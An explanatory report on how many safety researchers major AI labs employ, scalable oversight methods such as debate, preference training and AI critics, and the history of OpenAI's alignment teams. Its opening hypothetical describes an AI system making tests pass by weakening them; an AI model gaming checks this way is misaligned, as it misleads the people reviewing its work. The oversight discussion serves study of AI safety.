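# How many safety researchers AI laboratories employ, and whether small alignment teams can be enough for scalable oversight

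## Scalable oversight, and who counts as a safety researcher

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ most of their researchers to make those systems more capable. Far fewer work on safety, and only some of those work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check its work. Alignment teams have at times had fewer than ten members. Some people in the field think that is dangerously few, some think a handful of good researchers can do the job, and others doubt that headcount matters much. The headcounts themselves depend heavily on which jobs are counted as safety work.

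### A code change too large to read

Suppose a reviewer at a software company must approve every change to its program before release. Her colleagues used to send her changes of about a hundred lines, and she read them. Now an AI system sends her a change of 40,000 lines, with a note that every test passes. Reading it properly would take weeks, and by then the system would have sent dozens more.

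The system may have done exactly what she asked, or it may have made the tests pass by weakening them. Its programming skill doesn't determine which it did, so researchers distinguish alignment from capability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) framed alignment as the problem of creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) offers a more practical test. A system is capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as a little extra training on good examples, gets it to do the task well. It is misaligned if it has that capability but still does the task badly when simply asked to do it.

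Scalable oversight, the reviewer's half of the problem, covers methods that let people, usually with AI help, judge and correct systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. The reviewer has too much code to check, and some of it may be too hard for her to understand. Researchers have defined the field around each of these difficulties. A 2016 definition, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, is about making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues' definition is about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors.

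Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI will produce too much work for humans to review long before that work becomes too difficult for them to review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and one Anthropic employee described days when "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Company figures and a staff anecdote are weak evidence, but Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. (Comments per line only roughly measure attention, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say.) Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, suggests that difficulty is mostly not a problem yet. He told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman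 yet.

### Methods for judging what one cannot check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks into three groups by how much a person can contribute. In the first, a person can demonstrate the task and the system can learn by imitation. In the second, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well, as with a simulated robot's backflip. The 40,000-line change belongs in the third, where the flaw is too subtle or the explanation too hard for a person to judge the work at all.

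Training on human preferences works for the backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers, and the system trained to score well on those predictions. People therefore had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The reward model predicts preferences in the way that chess ratings predict who will win a game. If R is the total reward that the model assigns to a clip, the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)). The method is limited by the person's judgment, since a reviewer choosing between two changes she cannot understand will reward whichever looks more convincing.

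AI-written critiques are meant to help a human reviewer find errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained "critic" models at OpenAI to describe errors in code, so that a reviewer could start from a list of suspect passages. Critics also report bugs that do not exist, so the reviewer has to check which ones are real.

In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and each trains to win. For example, one might claim that a code change is safe and the other point to a flaw, and they would argue until the dispute came down to a few lines that the judge can read. Irving and colleagues intended debate to work even when an answer is too long for the judge to read in full, because the debaters reveal only small parts of it. The method depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show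 where this holds. In theory, debate greatly expands the set of problems a judge can settle. If the judge can only run quick checks (computations in polynomial time), judging single answers can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Debate between perfect players can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. Real judges are not algorithms, however. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a trial in which debate made human judges more accurate but did not reliably help weaker AI models acting as judges.

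Recursive reward modelling builds the helper in stages. People train a first system on tasks they can judge alone. That system then helps them judge a harder task, and the assisted judgements train the next system. The reviewer's first assistant would learn from short changes she can read, then help her assess the long one. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If that assumption fails at some stage, or if an early assistant has a flaw she missed, the problem carries over to later stages.

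Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, errors included, without making the supervisor any stronger. Experimenters measure how far the strong model surpasses its supervisor. In these experiments the supervisor is a smaller model, which stands in for a human facing a superhuman system. The reviewer would mark a thousand changes as well as she could, with some mistakes, and hope that the system learned what she was trying to mark rather than her mistakes.

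*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scalable oversight methods are hard to test because they are meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Bowman and colleagues address this with an experimental design called sandwiching, which they take from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result only at the end. For the code change, a trainee would review it with an AI system, and a veteran who knows the program thoroughly would grade their review.

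Commercial products use preference training. Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one of the more ambitious protocols in production, though laboratories do not publish everything. McAleese and colleagues did at least try their critics on real ChatGPT training data, where the critics found hundreds of errors in data rated "flawless".

### The other jobs called safety

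Many people who work on safety at a laboratory do nothing of this sort.

| Kind of work | What the people do | Bearing on scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Develop and test ways to make a system pursue what people intend | Direct: the methods above belong here |
| Interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts a person can follow | Supporting: could expose deception that the output hides |
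| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could, for example, help design a biological weapon | Slight: they show when stronger oversight is needed |
| Safeguards against misuse | Build filters and monitoring to stop harmful users | Slight: some monitoring tools carry over |
| Policy | Write the company's release rules and deal with governments | None on the methods themselves |
| Security | Keep outsiders from stealing models | None on the methods themselves |

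The narrow count includes only people who mainly do alignment research on advanced systems. The broad count includes everyone in a safety role, down to the last row of the table. Interpretability is hard to classify because someone who sees it as a way to check a model's goals will put it in the narrow count, while someone who sees it as basic science may not. Evaluation teams can be hard to classify too, since some evaluations measure what a model is capable of and others measure whether it tends to do harm, which is an alignment question.

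*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives a rough breakdown of 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with improving human feedback, a category that includes preference training, debate and weak-to-strong experiments. Another 19 covered interpretability, 10 covered robustness (keeping a system reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), and 9 covered safety evaluations. The breakdown is more than two years old and counts papers rather than researchers. It also excludes work on systems already in use and technical measures against model theft, so it misses whole occupations, such as security.

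### Where safety and capabilities overlap

Preference training began as a safety technique and turned out to be one of the best ways to make a language model worth paying for. The clearest demonstration is InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's alignment team described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the team used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs. The team trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

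On tasks where the answer should stick to a given text, the resulting model made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the full-size version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' uses, spending on alignment was more cost-effective at the time than spending on larger models. In January 2022 OpenAI made these models the default for its paying developers, as its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced.

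A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following harmful ones. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. It also showed no significant improvement on standard tests of bias. The project therefore improved alignment, in the sense of doing what the user intends, and greatly improved the product, but it only partly improved safety in the everyday sense. The people who built it can't be clearly classed as either safety researchers or capabilities researchers (those whose main work is to make models more able, whatever the effect on safety). Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between the two in the field as a whole.

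Evaluations have the same trouble, because testing for a dangerous ability often means first training or equipping the model to be better at it. Money also influences which topics companies choose. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour ready-to-use feedback methods over speculative ones such as debate, because the returns come sooner. If they were right, a laboratory could have a large alignment department with very few people working on the reviewer's problem.

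### The staffing ratio

The usual summary figure is a staffing ratio, the number of other staff per safety researcher. The numerator can include everyone else at the company or only capabilities researchers, and the denominator can be the narrow or the broad count of safety researchers.

A hypothetical laboratory has 5,000 staff, of whom 1,000 are researchers. On the broad count, 300 of the researchers work in safety, and on the narrow count, 100 do. Using the narrow count, the ratio of all other staff to safety researchers is 49 to 1 (4,900 to 100), and the ratio of other researchers to safety researchers is 9 to 1 (900 to 100). Using the broad count, the ratio of other researchers to safety researchers is about 2.3 to 1 (700 to 300). A critic could therefore quote a ratio about twenty times higher than a press officer's for the same laboratory, with both ratios calculated correctly.

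The ratio of 49 is the least informative of these for anyone interested in research, because it compares alignment researchers with salespeople and accountants. The problem with the ratio of 9 is less obvious: its 900 "other researchers" include 200 who do other safety work. Without them, the laboratory has 7 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher.

Safety staff are harder to count at real companies than in this example. Policy and security staff often sit outside the research division, so a broad count that includes them isn't directly comparable to a count of researchers. Contractors may appear in neither count. Outsiders can't get a reliable headcount from the names on papers either. For example, Bowman and colleagues list nearly fifty names on their paper and describe nine as core contributors, some of whom worked outside Anthropic.

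Two questions follow for the real laboratories. The first is how many safety researchers they employ, and what method of counting each published figure is based on. The second is whether progress is limited mainly by staff or by something that hiring cannot supply. Staff are the binding constraint if hiring more people, with other inputs fixed, would speed the work more than increasing any other input.

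## How many safety researchers the laboratories employ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have declined to say how many people they employ on safety. Most of the available figures therefore come from outsiders, who used websites, staff profiles and publications. Their figures differ widely, mainly because they count different jobs as safety work.

### Counts of the whole field

The best-known ratio of machine-learning researchers to alignment researchers, about 300 to 1, dates from 2023 and is based on worldwide totals of roughly 100,000 and 300. The 300 came from an estimate of full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and was somewhat generous. The 100,000 was closer to a guess. About 30,000 people had attended the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, and it seemed plausible that the whole profession was at least three times that size.

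The figure is now outdated, and even in 2023 it didn't describe any laboratory. Most of the 100,000 worked at universities or at companies not involved with frontier models. Many weren't really capabilities researchers, because training a network to read X-rays, for example, does very little to make general-purpose systems more powerful. A ratio limited to people working on frontier models would have been much lower, but nobody had the data to calculate how much lower.

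A more detailed count followed in September 2025. Its compiler looked for organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people each one had. The totals were roughly 620 full-time equivalents in technical work, at 68 active organisations, and 489 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, at 45. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Technical safety research had therefore roughly doubled in three years, although some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year.

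This count measures how many people work at organisations known for AI safety. It omits university researchers who study how to make models robust but don't call it safety, as well as most Chinese institutes. Other errors push the total up. The non-technical list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with broad interests, and one of its own researchers thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The omissions probably outweigh the double counting, but "about 600" is still a rough figure.

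The September 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together they make up about 15% of the list's technical total, which would mean that most technical safety researchers worked elsewhere. These entries are probably the least reliable on the list, because companies with thousands of employees don't name their whole staff on their websites, as small non-profits often do.

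### The Glass.ai count

Olson (2026) gives the fullest count of laboratory staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of 18 March that Mint reprinted. The laboratories had declined to give her staffing figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to investigate.

Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It estimated that the four laboratories had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up about 3.4% of them. The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 safety staff, leaving 254 across the other three.

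To get these numbers, Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who did safety-related work. It defined that work broadly, to include aligning AI systems with human values, keeping the systems secure and making sure that they didn't drive users into psychosis.

Glass.ai also included people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might be working on safety. It counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, schemes in which a company pays people who report flaws in its products. These participants are usually outsiders, so some of the 373 may not have been employees.

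But a crawler can only find what people have put online. It will miss researchers with no public profile, and it may misclassify those whose profiles name their employer but don't describe their work. Olson acknowledged that the analysis probably missed relevant staff at every company. Nobody has checked the results against a staff list, so we can't tell which error is larger.

Three of the companies said the estimates were too low. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and Google DeepMind said it had "an extensive team" contributing across the company. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 materially understated the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". None of the three gave its own figure, and xAI didn't reply.

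The companies know their staff better than a web crawler does, so their objection deserves some weight. But they also have an interest in a high number, and any of them could have settled the matter by publishing one. Even if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true share was still under 7%. For the share to reach 10%, Glass.ai would have to have missed about two out of every three safety staff.

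Anthropic's reply conflates two complaints. The first is that Glass.ai missed people who work on safety full time, which a headcount could check. The second is that people on other teams do safety work as part of their jobs, which no count of job titles will capture. For example, an engineer who prepares training data may spend some of her week removing instructions for making weapons. Missing this work matters less for scalable oversight, since a few hours a week of data filtering wouldn't put anyone in the narrow count.

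The two outside figures for Anthropic are 40 in September 2025 and 119 in March 2026. Anthropic was hiring during those six months, but it is unlikely to have tripled its safety staff. Most of the gap probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition of safety staff.

The blog thezvi, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, gives a better figure for the company's total staff, about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Dividing 119 by 5,300 gives only an unreliable estimate, 2.2%, of the share who work on safety, because the two numbers are six months apart and Anthropic may have hired many people, in safety and in other roles, in between.

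In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Counting all three as safety work would add more people than Glass.ai had found at the whole company, but the narrow count would not change.

### What the companies report themselves

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks the companies to list their technical safety teams and to say whether each team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking harmful requests, or on longer-term research. It also asks for the number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers, with each person counted once under their main team. Complete answers would come close to giving both a broad and a narrow count of technical staff.

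Few companies have said how many safety researchers they employ. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published companies' answers to its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). xAI reported three people in a team that combined longer-term research with improvements to its models, and one more in product safety. Anthropic named four teams, working on alignment science, interpretability, adversarial testing and safeguards, but did not give their sizes. OpenAI listed the subjects its teams covered but also left out their sizes. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, called the matter confidential.

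The answers had changed little in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Anthropic submitted the same paragraph again. OpenAI gave more detail about its structure, naming two leaders and eight subteams or projects, but still gave no headcount. Meta named two teams. One of them covers preparedness, adversarial testing and alignment together, so even a headcount for it wouldn't show how many people do alignment research. The published answers contain no number for Google DeepMind either. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did give a number this time, reporting "10+" people in a safety centre that works on product safety.

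These surveys have produced two usable figures, both from companies outside the leading three. The xAI figure is still the best evidence about any single laboratory, because the company counted its own staff and sorted them by main team, but it is more than a year old. In 2026 xAI didn't return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. This doesn't show that xAI has no such team, because a company that answers no questions and publishes no safety research would look the same from outside either way.

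Oddly, the company with four people gave a number, while the companies with many more did not. Since a large safety department would be good publicity, the real numbers may be embarrassing, at least relative to the size of the company. The companies may also have more innocent reasons. Competitors could learn something about a company's plans from a headcount by team, and a company that believes its safety work is spread across many teams may think any single figure would mislead. All of these explanations are consistent with the silence, so it is not much evidence for any of them.

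### Publications as a second measure

Publications are easier to count than people, and they list dates and authors. But they reflect what a laboratory chooses to release, which can differ greatly from what its staff spend their time on.

The 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected can't show what share of research goes to safety, because the collection contains no other kind of paper. It may also leave out some safety work. Delaney and colleagues note that companies sometimes have good reasons to keep such work private, for instance when a safety method also makes models more useful and would help a competitor. Sometimes researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper. The results also depended on the details of the search, which relied partly on safety-related words in titles. A fault in the code made an early version omit relevant papers, which the final version restored.

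The Future of Life Institute has a more recent tally of papers, which extends a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch. The tally includes papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It excludes capabilities research, work on hallucinations, and the reports companies publish with each new model.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
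|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Alibaba Cloud has four papers on the list. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai have none. Z.ai nonetheless reports at least ten safety staff, so these figures should not be read as staff numbers. People who build product filters may do useful work for years without writing a paper that meets the criteria.

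In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to estimate the share of each laboratory's publications that were about safety, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He gave each title to a language model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, which estimated how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety estimate to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the probability that a publication was about safety changed over time.

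The safety share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, since Anthropic has the strongest safety reputation of the three. He concluded that this reputation came mostly from 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally. He acknowledged that a blog post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in a paper index, and that OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for posting than Anthropic. The 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't support a firm ranking.

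Readers of a forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found two larger problems. One was that the program had not searched the separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work. Finke agreed and said he would need to produce a second version. The omission must have lowered Anthropic's share, and if the company moved more of its safety posts to that blog over time, it could explain part of the decline.

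The decline also looks less alarming when safety papers are counted, because Anthropic's rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. The safety share could still fall if the company's other posts increased faster, and Finke himself suggested that the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had simply become more vocal. At Google DeepMind, the safety share rose slightly while the number of safety papers fell from 13 to 9.

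The other objection is that laboratories publish very little of the work that makes their best models more capable. This is more serious, because a better search could not resolve it. Finke replied that he would have expected at least the successful results to appear after about six months, and the critic answered that they rarely do. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 projects, of which 10 are about safety. It publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the other 90, keeping the rest from competitors. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications but 10% of its work. If the laboratory became more secretive about capabilities, safety's share of its publications could rise even while safety's share of its work fell.

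Google DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with Gemini, its main family of models, and it can publish that research freely. These papers make its safety share look smaller than it would be among people who work on frontier language models. Secrecy about capabilities inflates the safety share at every laboratory, while the scientific papers deflate it at Google DeepMind, so comparisons between companies are even less reliable than a figure for any one company.

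### What the estimates support together

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ratio | 2023 | Alignment researchers against all machine-learning researchers | About 300 to 100,000 | The larger number is a guess and covers far more than the laboratories |
| Field count, technical | September 2025 | Staff at organisations known for technical safety work | About 620, including 85 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Misses people without the label; little information on the laboratories |
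| Field count, non-technical | September 2025 | Staff in policy, governance and advocacy | About 490 | Includes institutes with much wider interests |
| xAI's own answer | July 2025 | Technical safety staff by main team | 4 | Old, and the company didn't repeat it |
| Glass.ai crawl | March 2026 | Anyone in a safety-related role at four laboratories | 373 of more than 11,000, with 119 at Anthropic | Depends on public profiles; three companies call it too low |
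| Z.ai's own answer | July 2026 | Technical staff in product safety | "10+" | Gives only a minimum |
| Safety papers | 2023 to May 2026 | Papers relevant to large-scale risks | 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI | Measures output rather than people |
| Safety share of publications | To the end of 2025 | Titles that a language model classed as safety | Rising at OpenAI, falling at Anthropic | Most capabilities work is unpublished |

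The safest conclusion is that safety staff, even broadly defined, were a small minority of employees at the four laboratories in early 2026. This would be true even if Glass.ai had found only a third of the safety staff. The narrow count must be smaller, but how much smaller is unknown. The 2025 field count suggests a few dozen people at each of the leading laboratories, but it is weak evidence because it relies on very little information about those laboratories.

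The number of safety staff also seems to vary widely between companies. One laboratory reports four, while an outsider can find 119 at another. Differences in definitions and dates don't explain the whole gap, so an industry average would describe neither laboratory well.

None of the estimates gives a ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers at a given laboratory, because nobody outside the companies knows how many capabilities researchers there are. As an illustration, if a fifth of Glass.ai's 11,000 employees were researchers, as assumed for the hypothetical laboratory in the previous section, and all 373 safety staff were among them, there would be about five other researchers for each safety worker, rather than 28 other employees.

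The companies could fill this gap fairly easily. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures for companies, governments and independent groups to track. The measures are meant to show how far AI systems are taking over AI research and whether people can still oversee it, but two would also provide information on staffing.

Chan and colleagues want to know how many AI researchers each company employs, by team and seniority. The count would exclude business and legal staff and people who build products on existing models, so it would supply the missing number of capabilities researchers. They rate it as fairly easy to collect because personnel departments already keep the records. They also want to know how widely researchers' performance varies, using evidence such as salaries or computing budgets, but they expect companies to be more reluctant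 to share that.

The second measure is how researchers divide their time. Tracking software would sort each person's working hours into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and checking the output of AI systems, and the company would report the average share for each activity. The proposed categories don't separate safety work from capabilities work. If a company added that distinction, outsiders could test Anthropic's claim that safety work happens throughout the organisation. An engineer who spent one day a week on safety would count as a fifth of a person, rather than as zero or one.

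Employees may object to time-tracking software that monitors their screens, and it can't record thinking they do away from their computers. Hours are also a poor measure of the quality of the work. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside groups start with a simpler method and estimate the number of researchers from public sources, much as Glass.ai did.

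## OpenAI's alignment teams, 2021 to 2026

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's safety teams than about any other laboratory's, largely because many members left and talked to reporters. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who were unhappy there. OpenAI created several of the teams to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

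| Team | Dates | Size | Task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable alignment | Existed by March 2023 | About 7 | Aligning systems that people cannot supervise unaided | Most of the alignment staff joined Superalignment |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 at the end | Aligning AI much smarter than humans | OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned the staff |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Unknown | Preparing for AGI, including its economic effects | OpenAI spread the staff among other teams |
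| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | 6 or 7 | Explaining and promoting the company's mission | OpenAI reassigned the staff |
| Preparedness | Still exists, according to OpenAI | Unknown | Testing models for catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported its closure in July 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Still exists | Unknown | Aligning and evaluating current models | Moved under a research executive in July 2026 |

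Reporters have published a figure for computing power only for Superalignment.

### A team of seven

In 2020 Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Jan Leike later led OpenAI's alignment team, which produced InstructGPT in 2022. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), the team's approach was to train AI systems on human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems (scalable oversight), and train them to do alignment research.

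By March 2023 the scalable alignment team had about seven members, according to For Our Posterity's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, the blog post that also gave the worldwide ratio of 300 to 1. OpenAI had about 400 employees, or roughly 56 others for each member of the team, though many weren't researchers. The post estimated DeepMind's equivalent group at 10 to 20 people out of more than 1,000, and Anthropic's alignment and interpretability staff at 20 to 30 out of somewhat over 100. These figures were the impressions of one blogger, who admitted to not having great numbers for DeepMind.

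According to the blogger, OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers, but there weren't many great ones working on the problem. The blogger didn't accuse the company of neglect.

### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a much larger effort in *Introducing Superalignment*. The new Superalignment team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Its leaders were Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Most of the old alignment team joined, along with researchers from elsewhere in the company. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research. Other staff would continue to work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT.

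OpenAI also promised the effort a large safety compute share (the fraction of a laboratory's research computing power that goes to safety research). Researchers need computing power to test oversight methods because the tests usually involve training and running large models. Leike said at the time that the promised 20% was "not a small amount".

OpenAI stated the pledge twice on the same page, first promising the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" and later "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The second version could mean that OpenAI would spread a fixed amount over four years or set aside a fifth of its existing chips for the whole period. The South China Morning Post omitted "to date" in its report, which made it easier to think the pledge also covered future purchases.

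The difference is large. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and its total capacity then doubled each year, to 200, 400 and 800 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all computing power, including later purchases | 20 | 300 |
| 20% of the July 2023 chips in every year | 20 | 80 |
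| 5% of the July 2023 chips in every year | 5 | 20 |
| The same 20 units, with most of them in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 20 |

The most generous reading of the 20% promise gives the researchers fifteen times as much computing power as the least generous. Team members didn't know which reading applied. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said that the company had never explained how to calculate the 20% and that the readings in the last three rows of the table were all possible.

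It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. OpenAI pledged it for work on the problem and said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so computing power used by other teams could count towards the pledge.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, whose article appeared in Fortune in May 2024, that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Superalignment's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, was far below 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings. Executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew,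 Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had been there from the start.

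In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Superalignment had actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said most of that compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". thezvi quotes the article at length in *OpenAI #16*.

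The two articles agree closely, but the second is not fully independent of the first, because the sources for both were mostly anonymous and some may have spoken to both sets of reporters. Kahn's sources said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. That is a believable reason for anonymity, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened former staff with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work, but in the passages thezvi quotes it does not deny the 1% to 2% figure.

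A share that small fits only the last row of the table, in which OpenAI would have supplied most of the compute in the fourth year. But Murati reportedly said the promise was unrealistic, and a plan to deliver the compute later would have been a much better answer. OpenAI then closed the team with more than three years of the pledge left. It could still have kept its word by giving the compute to other alignment projects, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, didn't say it would when they replied publicly to Leike's criticism. On the available evidence, OpenAI broke the pledge.

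### The departures of 2024

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight departures by mid-May 2024 among staff known for their concerns about safety. William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team in February. In April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, also of Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, Izmailov had already left that team to work on reasoning.

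Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within hours of each other on 14 May, as Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Three days later, Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted posts in which Leike said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

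Leike's complaint about compute matches what Kahn's sources said, but his complaint about priorities is harder to check. He soon took a senior post at Anthropic, a competitor. However, he criticized OpenAI while it could still threaten departing staff's equity, so he had something to lose.

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment the same week, a little over ten months after announcing it, and told the roughly 25 remaining staff that they would move to other teams. It put John Schulman, another cofounder, in charge of alignment, but he left for Anthropic in August. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* reported his explanation that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He denied leaving for lack of support and said the leadership had been very committed to investing in alignment. Two people who led alignment at OpenAI within months of each other therefore gave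 opposite accounts of the company's support for it.

The best estimate of the total loss came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his estimate that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. His count covered several teams, not just Superalignment. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and could no longer count the staff himself, but he still had friends there. The article names ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, so a loss of about 14 is plausible. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record, but didn't give a different number.

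Meanwhile, OpenAI's total staff grew from 770 in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. If Kokotajlo was right, AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of employees to about 1% in less than a year. The dates don't match exactly, and some of the new employees may have worked on other kinds of safety, but rounding or definitions are unlikely to explain a fall this large.

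### The teams that followed

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded another group, AGI Readiness, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Fortune (2024) reported that the group's staff would be "distributed among other teams".

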